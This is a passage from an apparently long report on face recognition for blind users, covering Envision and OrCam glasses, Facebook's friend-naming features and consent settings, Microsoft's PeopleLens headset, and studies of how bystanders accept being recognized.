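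It is less clear whether Envision still sells the older Envision Glasses in 2026. Its guide mentions a 2025 software pass and refers readers to purchase pages for two editions, which suggests only that the company sold and supported them into 2025. Envision built its newer glasses, Ally Solos, with the manufacturer Solos. Double Tap's *Envision Launches Ally Solos* gives an early price of $399, lower than that of earlier Envision glasses, and describes offline features as still to come.

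Envision says that Ally Solos can "recognize familiar faces", and Engadget's *Solos is equipping its smart glasses with an AI for the blind* also lists face recognition. Envision therefore seems to be keeping the feature, at least in its announcements. According to Double Tap's *Envision’s Next-Gen Wearables*, the glasses use the wearer's phone for processing. The phone could match faces itself, but it could just as well send the pictures to a server.

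Specialist devices now compete with mass-market glasses. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), Donald Overton, a US Army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, uses Meta's glasses to read menus and get through airports, and no longer carries a backpack full of assistive devices. Meta chose the example to promote its product, but it fits OrCam's own account of how its market changed. Reading text was a main reason to buy a MyEye, and a much cheaper device can now do it.

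Naming friends is different, because Meta has not released its face recognition feature, NameTag, and general assistants usually refuse to name people. A blind buyer who wants that function may still need a specialist product. But few people would pay £3,700 for it alone, so the function depends on a business that sells mostly other things. Putting software on other companies' glasses, as Envision does, is one solution, since a small firm then doesn't have to pay to develop hardware, but it leaves Envision dependent on what the hardware makers allow.

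### Why these products caused so little dispute

Neither product seems to have provoked anything like the fight over NameTag, even though, as Meta has pointed out, competitors already offer face recognition. The reasons are mostly conjecture, but some common explanations fit the facts better than others.

The small number of users probably matters. OrCam claims "tens of thousands" of users in 50 countries, a figure that appears to include people who use its handheld readers. Even 90,000 users would average only 1,800 per country. Most people have never stood in front of a MyEye, and the few who have may not have known what it was.

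Price is a weaker explanation. Seeing AI is free and also recognizes saved faces, so a high price can't be necessary for the public to stay calm. A high price does keep casual buyers away, and someone who wanted to misuse face recognition would be unlikely to start with a £3,700 reading aid. Ally Solos will be a better test, if it sells widely.

Visible hardware might reassure people too, since a camera clipped to a frame is easier to notice than one built into it. But bystanders who notice a camera can't tell from that alone that it recognizes faces. This advantage is also shrinking as the devices come to look more like ordinary glasses, which makes the cameras harder to spot. Envision sells Ally Solos in several frame styles, and Lee and colleagues cite research in which people with visual impairments preferred wearable cameras that resembled glasses.

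Local storage can explain public opinion of OrCam at most. Envision's glasses need the internet to give names, and its terms permit cloud backups, yet the public doesn't seem to view the two products differently. Few bystanders could know where either device stores faces.

A better explanation is the purpose of the devices, together with the small gallery. Lee and colleagues summarize research which found that people tend to accept cameras that help a blind person. The MyEye stores at most 100 faces, enrolled at close range, and cannot look up a passerby on the web. The research concerned assistive cameras in general, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it for these two products. It also offers little support for selling the same function to everyone, because bystanders could no longer assume that the wearer is blind.

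## Facebook's friend recognition for blind users, 2017 to 2021

Users of Seeing AI, OrCam MyEye and Envision Glasses have to save each friend's face themselves. Facebook's users had already attached names to their friends' faces by tagging one another in photos for other reasons, and Facebook computed faceprints from those photos. A blind person with 300 friends on the site could therefore have a large gallery without taking any pictures.

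Facebook researchers used these faceprints in a phone prototype that named friends in front of the camera. From December 2017, Facebook also used them on its site so that blind users could hear which of their friends appeared in a photo. It ended this feature in November 2021, along with the rest of its face recognition system.

### Accessibility Bot

For *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018) first interviewed eight legally blind people about their recent social activities. People who are legally blind can have some sight. Facebook Research (2018) notes that Yuhang Zhao, the lead author, did the work as an intern at the company, where two of the other three authors also worked.

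The interviewees usually found friends by waiting for a familiar voice, calling out or phoning. One woman had agreed to meet her blind husband inside the front door of a mall, but they came in from different sides. Eventually a stranger told her that he was standing about ten feet away. All eight interviewees wanted to know who was around them. Six also wanted to know where people were, five what they looked like, and three their facial expressions. Some wanted to know who had come with whom, or who was free to talk, which they couldn't learn from a name alone.

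The researchers then built Accessibility Bot, which appeared as a contact in Messenger, Facebook's messaging app. The user opened a chat with it on an Android phone and turned on the camera. The phone's screen reader announced how many faces were in view. When the user double-tapped the screen, the phone sent a picture to a server, which checked it for the user's friends. A few seconds later, the user heard the friends' names from left to right. The user could then swipe to a person to hear whether they were smiling or had glasses or a beard. The server discarded the picture afterward.

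The Bot could name someone only if that person was the user's Facebook friend and had "tag suggestions" turned on, a setting that let Facebook suggest their name when a friend uploaded a photo. To improve accuracy, the researchers also limited the search to the 200 friends whom software estimated to be closest to the user. In the earlier example of 500 strangers a day, at the stricter false match rate, searching 1,000 friends would produce a wrong name about every two days, while searching 200 would produce one about every ten days.

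The Bot called everyone else an "unknown person", so the user had no way to tell whether someone was a stranger, a friend who had turned the setting off, or a friend ranked 201st or lower.

### A week with the Bot

Six people aged 32 to 39 used the Bot for a week and filled in a short survey each day. Two were totally blind, two had very little sight, and two could see well enough to use a phone with magnification. All six tried it at home with family, five at small gatherings of friends, and three at work events. Each used it at least seven times. This isn't strong evidence of demand, because Zhao and colleagues asked them to use it on at least four days and paid them $100 for each day of the study.

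Four of the six found the Bot helpful. The two with very little sight rated it "very helpful". The two who were totally blind mostly found it no help, mainly because they had difficulty aiming the phone, though one of them viewed it slightly more favorably toward the end.

The researchers had deliberately left out spoken directions for centering a face. In an earlier experiment with such directions, blind participants took about 35 seconds per photo, which is too slow when people are moving around. Accessibility Bot announced only that a face was in view. Participants with some sight could finish aiming themselves, but blind participants often took photos in which faces were dark, blurred or partly outside the picture. The double tap sometimes shook the phone and blurred the picture further. At a big party, one woman with very little sight had to walk up to people and ask to take their photo,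 and by then she could probably have recognized a friend by voice.

Facebook's algorithm had scored above 97 percent on a test collection of more than 60,000 examples of about 2,000 people, taken from public photo albums. Participants' estimates of the Bot's accuracy ranged from 20 to 90 percent. The average was much lower than the test score, at 63 percent, but it reflects six people's impressions, based partly on what sighted companions told them. The researchers couldn't measure the real accuracy because they had chosen not to collect photos showing people outside the study, so there is no record of how often the Bot missed a friend or gave a friend's name to somebody else.

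Poor photos were probably the main cause of the errors, but there were others. One participant thought that the Bot missed people who looked very different from their profile pictures. Another used it on a weak connection without realizing that this slowed it down. After a few errors, one blind participant stopped trusting the Bot and said she would rather trust a human. A man with very little sight was more forgiving because he found even an unreliable name useful. A third participant wanted the Bot to give a confidence level, such as "60 percent sure".

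The double tap was also meant to protect bystanders by ensuring that the Bot recognized faces only when the user intended it to. All six participants would have preferred continuous recognition, which would also have let the software combine several frames instead of depending on one, possibly blurred, picture. Zhao and colleagues argue that the public debate about real-time face recognition neglects blind people, who want information that sighted people already have. This is a fair criticism of a debate that considers only privacy. But continuous recognition would have sent many more strangers' pictures to a server, and the criticism doesn't settle how many a phone should send.

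Most participants thought the Bot was acceptable to use in public. One blind man disagreed, fearing that pointing a phone around the room would make him "look like a creep" and draw attention to his disability. A blind woman mostly used it among blind friends, because sighted people didn't understand what she was doing and she didn't want them to see her struggle with it. Others would have preferred a less noticeable camera, in glasses or on a cane.

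Participants said that friends and family supported their use of the Bot. The researchers didn't interview those friends, so the study doesn't show whether they knew that their old tagged photos made the recognition possible. One participant liked that the Bot ignored people who weren't his Facebook friends, which he thought would solve the privacy problem. Another wanted it to recognize people she saw regularly who weren't on Facebook. Someone would have had to enroll those people by hand, as with OrCam.

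### Friends' names in photo descriptions

Blind people didn't need to aim a camera on Facebook because someone had already taken the picture. Facebook had built software that automatically wrote alt text, a description that a screen reader can speak. *Automatic Alt-text* describes a two-week trial of the software with about 9,000 users of Apple's screen reader. Such descriptions can also help people with their own pictures. For *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2017) interviewed 12 visually impaired people and found that they wanted to share photos but had trouble identifying and choosing them.

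*Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes a system that detected faces, objects and themes in photos. A blind user might hear that a photo showed two people outdoors, but not who they were unless someone had tagged them.

Facebook began naming people in photos for blind users on 19 December 2017. Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology*, explains that the software compared new uploads with the faceprints from tagged photos, so a screen reader user could hear who was in a photo even if nobody had tagged them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook unveils AI-powered feature to help the blind use its site* (2017) shows Matt King, a blind Facebook engineer, demonstrating the feature. King says in *Facebook’s Accessibility Settings Make The Site Easier* that it named only a user's friends who had face recognition turned on.

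In 2021, Facebook's photo descriptions named people in about 4 percent of photos. Many photos show no people, and many friends had the face recognition setting off, but Facebook didn't publish a breakdown that would explain the figure.

### How friends came to have the setting on

A blind user heard a friend's name only if the friend's account setting allowed it. EPIC's *In re Facebook and Facial Recognition*, a US privacy group's account of its 2018 complaint to regulators, states that Facebook turned tag suggestions on for all users by default in 2013. When the company introduced the broader face recognition setting, it carried over people's earlier choices, so those who had left tag suggestions on were now also recognizable in photo descriptions for blind friends.

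| Date | What Facebook did | Result for someone who took no action |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Turned on tag suggestions by default | On |
| From December 2017 | Introduced the face recognition setting outside Canada and the EU | Same as their tag suggestions setting |
| September 2019 | Moved remaining tag suggestions users to the new setting | Off |
| November 2021 | Announced the end of the system | Facebook would delete any faceprint |

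Facebook notified people of the change in early 2018. According to EPIC, the notice was a text box at the top of the news feed that linked to the settings but had no opt-out button, and it disappeared when the user refreshed the page.

In Europe, where Facebook had stopped using face recognition in 2012, the company brought it back in 2018 with a pop-up asking for consent. The Norwegian Consumer Council's report *Deceived by Design* (2018) examined the pop-up using test accounts. Pressing "Accept and continue" turned face recognition on, and refusing took four more clicks. The pop-up listed helping people with visual impairments as one of the purposes. Users who considered refusing read that, if they were in a photo but not tagged, people with screen readers would not be told they were there.

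That warning was true, and a friend might reasonably want to know it. But Forbrukerrådet objected that the pop-up described only benefits and left out how else Facebook might use the data. Since one switch covered all the uses, a person who wanted only to help a blind friend also had to accept the other uses. Facebook had defended the single switch in 2017 by saying that people preferred a simpler control. Biometric Update's *Facebook faces allegations of privacy violations and manipulating consent for facial recognition* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company gave people clear information.

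In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) alleged that Facebook's updated data policy suggested people had to opt in to face recognition, when tens of millions still had tag suggestions on by default. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* puts the number at about 60 million. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, mostly over other privacy matters, and to obtain express consent before using face recognition in ways that went materially beyond what it had told users. Consumer Reports had also found that some users lacked the new setting.

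*An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook* (Narayanan, September 2019) announced that people who still had the old setting would see a notice with buttons to turn face recognition on or keep it off. If they did nothing, it would be off. People who already had the new setting received no notice, even though some had it on only because of the 2013 default. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the change for those asked, but objected that Facebook hadn't asked everyone and that the notice didn't mention risks such as theft by hackers or seizure by governments.

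### The shutdown in November 2021

In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that Facebook would shut the system down over the following weeks and delete more than a billion people's faceprints. Pesenti was head of AI at Meta, Facebook's newly renamed parent company. Photo descriptions would still give the number of people in a picture but would no longer use face recognition to name them.

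Pesenti acknowledged that blind users would lose "a valuable feature that makes our platforms more accessible", which could tell them that a photo showed a high school friend or a former colleague. He weighed this against growing public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Meta would focus on narrower uses, such as helping people get back into locked accounts.

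The announcement doesn't mention lawsuits, but they may well have contributed to the decision. *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face* notes that the company had agreed that year to pay $650 million to settle a class action. Meta could have kept naming friends for blind users and dropped everything else, but that would still have required a central database of faceprints, so it would have addressed only part of the criticism.

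Privacy advocates mostly welcomed the decision. In Consumer Reports' *CR applauds Facebook for eliminating use of controversial facial recognition technology*, the policy analyst Maureen Mahoney commended it but said that real privacy also required a federal law. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021), pointed out that Facebook was keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. With the model and the tagged photos, the company could presumably compute the deleted faceprints again.

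Public responses from organizations of blind people are much harder to find. Cool Blind Tech, a technology news site for blind readers, reported the loss and noted that names would still be available where people had tagged photos by hand. Blind users therefore depended more on sighted friends to add tags. The six participants in the study of Accessibility Bot had argued years earlier that they had an equal right to recognize their friends, but they were too few to represent everyone who lost the feature.

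### A platform setting as consent

Facebook's setting had one clear advantage over a private gallery, because the person whose face was being recognized controlled it. A Facebook user could turn recognition off for every blind friend at once without asking anyone, whereas a friend saved in Seeing AI or a MyEye has to ask the blind user to delete the entry. Pesenti states that Facebook held no faceprint for people who had the setting off.

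This control helps only people who know about it. Pesenti says the people with faceprints had "opted in", but some of them very probably never made a choice. *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face* reports that Facebook had 1.8 billion daily users and that more than a third of them had the setting on. Unless the true share was above 55 percent, some of the billion faceprints belonged to people who didn't use Facebook every day and were more likely to miss a notice in the news feed.

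The switch was also too coarse for what many people might want. Someone could be happy for a blind sister to hear their name but not a former partner who was still on their friends list. Agreeing to help the sister also let Facebook suggest tags to other friends. A private gallery is better in this respect, at least when the user asks first, because the friend agrees to be recognized by one particular person.

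Neither arrangement obtains the consent of bystanders, who in Facebook's case included people without accounts who appeared in other people's photos.

Central storage also let Facebook add new uses in 2017 for faceprints that people had allowed for tagging, and take the names away from blind users four years later. Blind users with galleries on their own devices would not have lost the names, but no one could have deleted a billion faceprints from private devices with a single decision.

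A better design might let a blind user ask one friend for permission to recognize them, which the friend could give and later withdraw. If the friend agreed, their faceprint would go only to the blind user's phone, which would do the matching. Pesenti wrote that recognition on people's own devices could allow useful applications while preserving privacy and control, and that Meta would keep exploring it for future devices. Meta later did so with a face recognition feature for its glasses.

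## PeopleLens: a headset that shows people when they are recognized

PeopleLens is a research headset from Microsoft that speaks the names of enrolled people to a blind child. One version also had a light on top that showed people when the headset had detected and recognized them. Seeing AI, MyEye and Facebook's software gave the result only to the blind user.

The headset came out of Project Tokyo, which Microsoft started in 2016 with researchers in the US, Britain, China, Japan and India. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Project Tokyo helps visually impaired users see with AI and AR*, the group began by following athletes and spectators with varying levels of vision from Britain to that year's Paralympic Games. In Microsoft's *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces*, Peter Bosher, a blind audio engineer who worked with the team, says groups are hard for him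 because once more than two or three people are talking, they use eye contact and body language to show who should speak next.

The team later focused on children born blind. Many of them badly want friends but struggle to start conversations with classmates, and often an adult has to tell them who is in the room. The researchers hoped the headset would let a child find a friend and walk over.

### From the cameras to a spoken name

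The first version was a modified HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset. Grayson, Thieme and colleagues removed its display lenses and connected it over Wi-Fi to a box with two powerful graphics processors, which did the computing (*A Dynamic AI System for Extending the Capabilities of Blind People*, 2020).

*Social Sensemaking with AI* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) describes how PeopleLens recognizes people. Three grayscale cameras cover nearly 160 degrees, and a color camera covers the center. The software finds each person's body and pose, then uses the pose to crop the face. One model returns a set of possible identities for the cropped face, while others estimate where the person is looking and what they are doing.

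A tracking program combines the results into a map of everyone within four meters, including people now behind the wearer, and updates it 12 to 15 times a second. Distances estimated from a flat picture are unreliable, so the tracker depends mostly on direction. If it detects someone in nearly the same direction as before, it assumes it is the same person. It also keeps people on the map for ten seconds after the cameras last saw them, so the child can look away without losing them. Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) note in *Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness* that this can leave "ghosts" of people who have gone. They recommend a limit of eight people, since a larger group makes the tracker slower and less accurate.

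The child hears the map through spatial audio, sound that seems to come from specific directions. A short "bump" comes from where a person is. If the child looks straight at someone enrolled, the name follows from the same direction. If the software hasn't identified the person within a tenth of a second, the child hears a click. A woodblock sound then changes pitch when the child's head is tilted too high or too low, and a snap signals that the head is centered on a face. Blind users of Facebook's phone prototype had no such help with aiming. Turning toward a face also gives the cameras a better picture and shows the other person that the child is paying attention.

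Earlier versions gave much more information. The team designed the headset with TH, a 12-year-old boy born blind, who kept asking, "Can I have it all at the same time?" In the next session, the headset gave him names, an overview of everyone tracked and the number of people looking at him. By the end he was lying on the floor, exhausted. After that, the headset spoke a person's name only when he looked directly at them.

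Recognition from single frames was poor. In a test on 14 minutes of video of 18 children doing school activities, the software detected 79 percent of people but correctly named only 18 percent. Its precision for names was 22 percent, which would mean nearly four in five of the names it assigned were wrong. Tracking people over many frames and guiding the child toward faces should improve this considerably, but the team did not measure how often the names the child heard were right.

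### A light for the person in view

When the team took the headset out of the lab, they noticed that people often shifted position to help it identify them. But these people couldn't tell whether this had worked. Playing the sounds aloud would have let them know, but TH felt awkward about others hearing them, so the team instead fixed a half-ring of small lights to the top of the headset.

A white light moves along the half-ring to show where the nearest person is, and it flashes green when the headset tells the child that person's name. If the white light is off to one side, the person can move toward the center to be recognized.

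The first version showed a light for everyone in view, but it looked like Christmas tree lights and people couldn't tell which light was theirs, so the team showed a light only for the nearest person. They used this design in two of TH's drama lessons, where they saw children and adults use the light to be seen and occasionally to hide. Grayson and colleagues had suggested both uses. Grayson and colleagues also hoped that showing what the headset was doing would ease worries about a device that detects people unobtrusively. The evidence for the light is encouraging but limited, since most of it comes from the researchers' observations in those two lessons.

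People who are not enrolled can get the white light too, but it should never turn green for them. The white light tells them that the headset has detected them, whereas the recording light on consumer glasses shows only that a camera is in use. It doesn't tell them that the software may also have analyzed their face to check whether they were enrolled. An enrolled classmate who is looking away gets the same white light, so a white light doesn't show whether someone is enrolled. Anyone behind the nearest person gets no light, although the headset may be tracking them.

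The green flash means that the headset has spoken a name, but the name may be wrong. If the headset mistook a boy called Oscar for somebody else, Oscar would still see green and wouldn't hear the wrong name, so he would probably find out only when TH greeted him.

### Consent in the school

The headset could have identified 30 children at TH's school. The parents of 23 of them agreed to let the team train the software on their children's faces, and the team discarded the pictures immediately afterward. Morrison and colleagues don't report whether the parents of the other seven refused or never answered. Either way, the team apparently left those children out of the gallery, so TH would have heard a bump and a click for them instead of a name. At Facebook, by contrast, many people who never answered stayed in the system.

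The cameras still captured children who were not enrolled, but the team limited what it recorded. In the drama lessons, it saved no video or audio, only TH's head movements, the poses of the people around him and written notes. It could replay this record without showing who anyone was. All participants at the school, or their parents, had consented to the research. Some families may have accepted the headset in the classroom but not wanted it to name their child.

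The light may have revealed these decisions. A classmate who never saw it turn green could work out that the headset didn't recognize him, and so could the children next to him. The team had considered a related problem, that the software might fail to recognize a child with an unusual face. They asked teachers to watch for anyone the headset recognized inconsistently, and had a plan for collecting data to find the cause.

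Parents decided whether the headset could learn a child's face, but the light gave the children some control too. A child whose parents had agreed could still turn away if he didn't want TH to hear his name that day.

### What the researchers saw and what they hoped for

*PeopleLens* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021), a short magazine article, describes TH's idea of how he might use the headset. A blind boy walks into a classroom, uses the bumps to work out where people are, and goes to find Oscar. Oscar sees that the light is off-center, so he moves. The boy then hears Oscar's name, and they look at a Lego figure together. The team decided not to try this, in case the technology failed and disrupted a lesson.

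The work with TH lasted seven months but included only seven sessions, three of them in the lab. He had said the headset should mainly help him find his friends, but while building a Lego bridge with three classmates, he used it to keep track of the adults and greeted his teachers by name as they came and went. His mother explained that "knowing where the adults are keeps you from getting in trouble."

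At a family lunch, TH turned toward people when he spoke to them. His grandmother said that it used to be his ear that talked to her and "now it's his whole person". The researchers compared this with his first lab session, when he leaned over the table with his head in his hand. The comparison is not strong, because the place and the company were different, and at lunch he was also talking to an engineer about a new feature of the headset. Technology was his favorite subject.

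He also moved his head slightly from side to side, which made the headset repeat names. He did this 28 times in 54 minutes at the lunch. The researchers thought he might be refreshing his memory of where people were, or trying to make eye contact, but TH didn't know he was doing it. In the drama lessons he still walked through the middle of groups, past people whose names the headset had given him.

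In a later pilot, teachers and parents used the headset with three blind boys, aged 7, 11 and 13, without a researcher present. The boys played games designed to teach them where people were and how to get their attention. In one game, the other players sat around a table, each with a different sound to make, and the boy conducted them by turning his head. Each boy wore the headset for only one to two hours in total over six to ten weeks. The oldest liked that he could "just say hi to people". All three educators gave it the top rating as a tool for teaching social interaction, but they came from a network that had worked on technology research before, and Morrison and colleagues didn't measure what the boys learned.

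During a game at home in the pilot, people changed places behind the youngest boy, where the cameras couldn't follow them. The headset then spoke the wrong name, which confused him because he could smell who was really there.

The boys, their educators and the parents of the other children all gave consent for the pilot. The headsets had no outward light because the team couldn't get a suitable battery certified for use without a researcher present, so the pilot couldn't show whether the light helps. Because of the pandemic, only one of the boys used the headset at school.

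There is also some doubt about what counts as success. Wieland, Koch and Sedlmair (2026) interviewed 17 people with visual impairments for *The Ambivalent Experience of Eye Contact for People with Visual Impairments* and warn that such devices can reinforce sighted people's expectations about eye contact. Morrison and colleagues had raised a similar concern about their own work. One parent in the pilot was moved by how natural the oldest boy looked with the headset on, but wondered how much of that came from "my ingrained social expectations as a sighted person". Facing people when they talk may well make it easier for a child to make friends, but it may also take effort that mainly makes sighted people comfortable.

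### From the HoloLens to lighter glasses

The heavy headset and bulky computer had limited what families and teachers could do. Greener (2022) reported in *Nreal, Microsoft Use AR to Support Blind Children* that the software moved in March 2022 to lighter Nreal glasses connected to a phone. People enroll in this version by taking several photographs of themselves with that phone. Microsoft said the software converts the photographs into faceprints and doesn't store the photographs. The software speaks names only within four meters, though it can play a bump sound for someone up to ten meters away. Microsoft also said the technology shows classmates when the child has "seen" them, but did not describe a light on the new glasses.

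The University of Bristol planned to have children aged 5 to 11 use the headset for three months, starting in September 2022. *Put Your Hands Up* (2025), a later paper from the collaboration, followed five blind and sighted children in a teacher-led classroom. The headset made the situation more complex for them and affected how often they tried to get each other's attention and how the others reacted.

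Jones's Microsoft-sponsored doctoral thesis, *Investigating Mixed Visual Joint Attention to Inform Technology Design* (2025), describes a blind girl who played with sighted classmates with and without a headset. As the activity became livelier, the sighted children stopped telling her what was happening, and at one point she tried to get the attention of an empty room. The headset may not have caused this, but the episode supports Jones's conclusion that the technology has to help the whole group and not only the blind child, which was also the reason for the light.

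Microsoft said in 2022 that PeopleLens was not for sale, and it does not seem to have become a product since. Wieland and colleagues still described it as a prototype in 2026.

### Using the light and the enrollment procedure elsewhere

In a school, researchers know in advance who will be in the room, so they can write to the parents and explain the light to the class. An office team or a choir would be similar, as long as people could refuse without pressure from a manager or the group.

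Enrollment could work almost anywhere, because a friend can take the photographs on the wearer's phone. The green flash would be useful outside a school too, because someone who agreed at dinner to be enrolled could notice when the glasses recognize them on a street three years later. The four-meter limit on names helps, because people could easily miss a small light from across the street.

The light is much less useful for strangers. Classmates had time to experiment with it, but a passerby may have only two seconds and no idea what the colors mean. On a busy street, most people would not be the nearest person and would get no light. The tracker would also work poorly there, since the team had already ruled out TH's lunch hall, which held more than a hundred people, as technically unfeasible. Even a stranger who understood the white light would see it only after the headset had detected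 them, and would have to turn away to avoid recognition, so the light notifies some bystanders without obtaining their consent.

A flashing half-ring on the head also draws attention to the wearer's disability, and some blind adults who tried Facebook's phone prototype wanted a less noticeable camera. Glasses could instead have a single small light that flashes only when they speak an enrolled person's name. This would be easier to wear in public and would still show friends when they are recognized, which is what they most need to know. But strangers would no longer see even the white light.

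## Experiments with blind wearers and the people around them

Most people around a PeopleLens wearer were classmates, teachers and relatives who had heard about the research. Adults who wear a similar device at work or in public buildings also meet people who know nothing about it. Two research groups studied those settings by asking blind people what information they would like from a device and sighted people what information they would let it share.

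### A walk down a corridor

Two papers describe the same corridor experiment with ten blind and forty sighted participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent results. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2020) reports what the participants thought of the glasses, and the 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues mostly analyzes what the cameras captured.

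Each blind participant put on smart glasses and walked down the corridor eight times, each time with a different person walking toward them. When the glasses announced that someone was near, the participant was supposed to ask that person for the number of the closest office. Four of the eight people were strangers, and four were laboratory members whom the participant had met beforehand and whose faces the glasses had learned. The glasses gave the person's distance and position and whether the person was looking at the wearer. They also gave a name if recognition confidence was high, and otherwise an estimate of gender and age.

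Name recognition scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both wrong and missed names. This is a modest result for a test with five enrolled people who appeared one at a time in a corridor.

Some of the difficulty arose because the other person's head was often missing from the camera pictures. It was in nearly every picture when the person was more than two meters away, but in only 56 percent on average when they were closer. During conversations, the head was missing more often for three participants who had been blind from birth and had never used a wearable camera. For one of them, it was missing from up to 91 percent of the pictures. Video from a fixed camera showed that these participants stood next to the person they were talking to, without facing them.

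The software detected only about a third of the heads in the pictures, and 80 percent of those it missed belonged to people more than five meters away, whose faces were too small. The glasses therefore worked best between about two and five meters. A wearer could hear a friend's name as the friend approached, but the glasses might stop detecting the friend once the two began to talk. One participant noticed that the glasses kept reporting a person who had already walked away.

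Seven of the ten blind participants felt confident about interpreting the names, apparently because they could check them. One had learned a laboratory member's voice and heard it when the glasses gave that person's name. A wearer can only check a name this way after the other person speaks, but the name is most useful before then.

### What the blind participants wanted to hear

The blind participants rated the importance of six facts about a person: distance, position, head pose (whether the person is looking at the wearer), name, gender and age. They rated distance, head pose and position highest, ahead of the name, and age lowest.

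The task probably explains much of this. A person who needs an office number can ask anybody, so whether somebody is close and paying attention matters more than who they are. One man said that now that people talk on their phones, he can't tell whether they are talking to him. When the researchers asked about social contact more generally, participants agreed that face recognition would help them start conversations with people they knew. Their average rating was 2.1 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.4 for descriptions of people they didn't know.

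None of them enrolled anyone during the study, but several talked about how they would use the feature. One woman realized she would have to build a collection of pictures and said, "I wouldn't mind doing that if my friends wanted to." Another liked the idea of greeting people by name before they spoke to her, and a man wanted to find one particular person in a group. Participants also rated themselves willing to supply many photos of people they knew if those people agreed (2.1 on the same scale).

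The woman who mentioned her friends' wishes had been to a convention of the American Council of the Blind, in rooms full of blind people who didn't know who else was there. She suggested that they could all give each other their pictures. Everyone who took part would be both a wearer and an enrolled person, so they would know from their own use what they were agreeing to, though the arrangement would still leave out the hotel staff.

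These remarks came from ten people aged 49 to 73 who liked technology. The remarks show that some blind users see asking friends as a normal part of enrollment, but not how many would ask in practice.

### What sighted people would let the device tell

For the online part of the 2020 study, Lee and colleagues used answers from 180 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Respondents first watched a video of a blind person with a camera walking past someone. A second video showed what the camera picked up and what the blind person heard.

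More than 85 percent of the online group would accept a device that told their name to a blind person they knew. If they didn't know the wearer, a little over 30 percent would accept it and more than half objected. The sighted participants who had walked down the corridor were even more negative about being named to a blind stranger, but more comfortable than the online group with a device that only detected their presence and distance.

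Respondents distinguished sharply between a wearer they knew and one they didn't. A device limited to enrolled people makes roughly the same distinction, so this finding is the best support in these studies for a gallery of friends.

Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues (2018), in *Up to a Limit?*, found a similar attitude among office workers by a different method. The method, called paratyping, lets people react to a device that doesn't exist yet as if they had just encountered it. Two researchers, one blind and one sighted, took turns wearing a HoloLens headset in the cafeterias, meeting rooms and work areas of two technology organizations. When people noticed it, another researcher gave them a card saying that the wearer probably already knew their name, exact age, height, weight and birthday. None of this was true, and the researchers said so when people returned the survey.

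In the 61 usable responses, people rated how upset they would be if the wearer received various facts about them, from 1 for indifferent to 5 for very upset. Each person answered about one group of facts, such as contact details or education, so some averages come from only nine people. They minded little if a blind co-worker learned their name, with averages between 1.1 and 2.0 depending on the group, but the average for their address was 3.3. They were less willing to share a name that came from social media than one that came from work, although it would usually be the same name.

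In nine follow-up interviews, several people said they wanted to meet the wearer first. One man didn't want a stranger to find out his name, but once he had introduced himself, he wouldn't mind if the device supplied it the next time. A woman thought reminders after a first meeting were fine, but getting information about everybody in a corridor was "a bit scary." Enrolling people when they introduce themselves would suit both.

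The second survey project consisted of two online surveys about smart glasses at a social gathering. *Privacy Considerations of the Visually Impaired with Camera Based Assistive Technologies* (Akter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports the results, and *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders* (2021) covers them at greater length. One survey had 128 visually impaired respondents, 84 of them totally blind, and the other had 136 sighted respondents. Both groups rated eleven facts, including distance, clothing, facial expression, age and weight, but the sighted respondents were not asked about names.

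The table compares what sighted people in the three projects said about a blind wearer. Lower numbers mean more willingness in the column for Ahmed and colleagues but less in the column for Akter and colleagues.

| Fact | Lee and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues: how upset (1–5) | Akter and colleagues: how comfortable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or distance | Widely accepted | 1.2 if visible, 1.8 if out of sight | 4.4 |
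| Name | Over 85% accept if they know the wearer, over 30% if they don't | 1.1–2.0 | Not asked |
| Where the person is looking | About 30% object | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Expression or emotion | 36% object in person, 48% online | 1.4 | 2.9 (for how reasonable it is to share) |
| Appearance | Age and ethnicity among the least welcome | 1.2 for clothing | 3.9 on average |

Attitudes toward sharing emotions differed between the projects. The office workers hardly minded a blind colleague hearing that they looked tired or sad, while many respondents in the other two projects objected to sharing their expressions. The office survey included a reminder that sighted colleagues could already see this information, which may have contributed to the difference. People may also trust a colleague more than a stranger at a party.

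Blind people want some of the information that sighted people are reluctant to give. In the surveys by Akter and colleagues, visually impaired respondents rated the usefulness of information about behavior, such as what someone is doing or feeling, at 3.8 and about appearance at 2.7. Sighted respondents were slightly less comfortable sharing their behavior than their appearance, but they considered it more reasonable for a blind person to learn about behavior. Some of them apparently accepted the need for information they disliked sharing.

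The blind participants in the corridor cared least about age, and it was among the facts that sighted people most wanted to withhold. Age estimates such as the "32-year-old man" in the Seeing AI demonstration therefore seem to have little support from either group, at least in ordinary social situations.

### Acceptance of a blind wearer and of other wearers

The results don't show that people who accept camera glasses on a blind person would accept the same glasses on any wearer.

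Lee and colleagues asked people to rate use by blind people and use by anyone on a scale from −3 to 3. Online respondents who had watched the first video gave average ratings of 2.2 and 1.0, and participants in the corridor gave 2.4 and 0.6. Both groups mildly approved of general use at first, but their approval fell after they learned what the device could detect. One person first wrote that such glasses were fine because "it doesn't cause any inconvenience to others." After the second video, they worried about someone using personal information "for some bad purpose" and moved from strong agreement to moderate disagreement.

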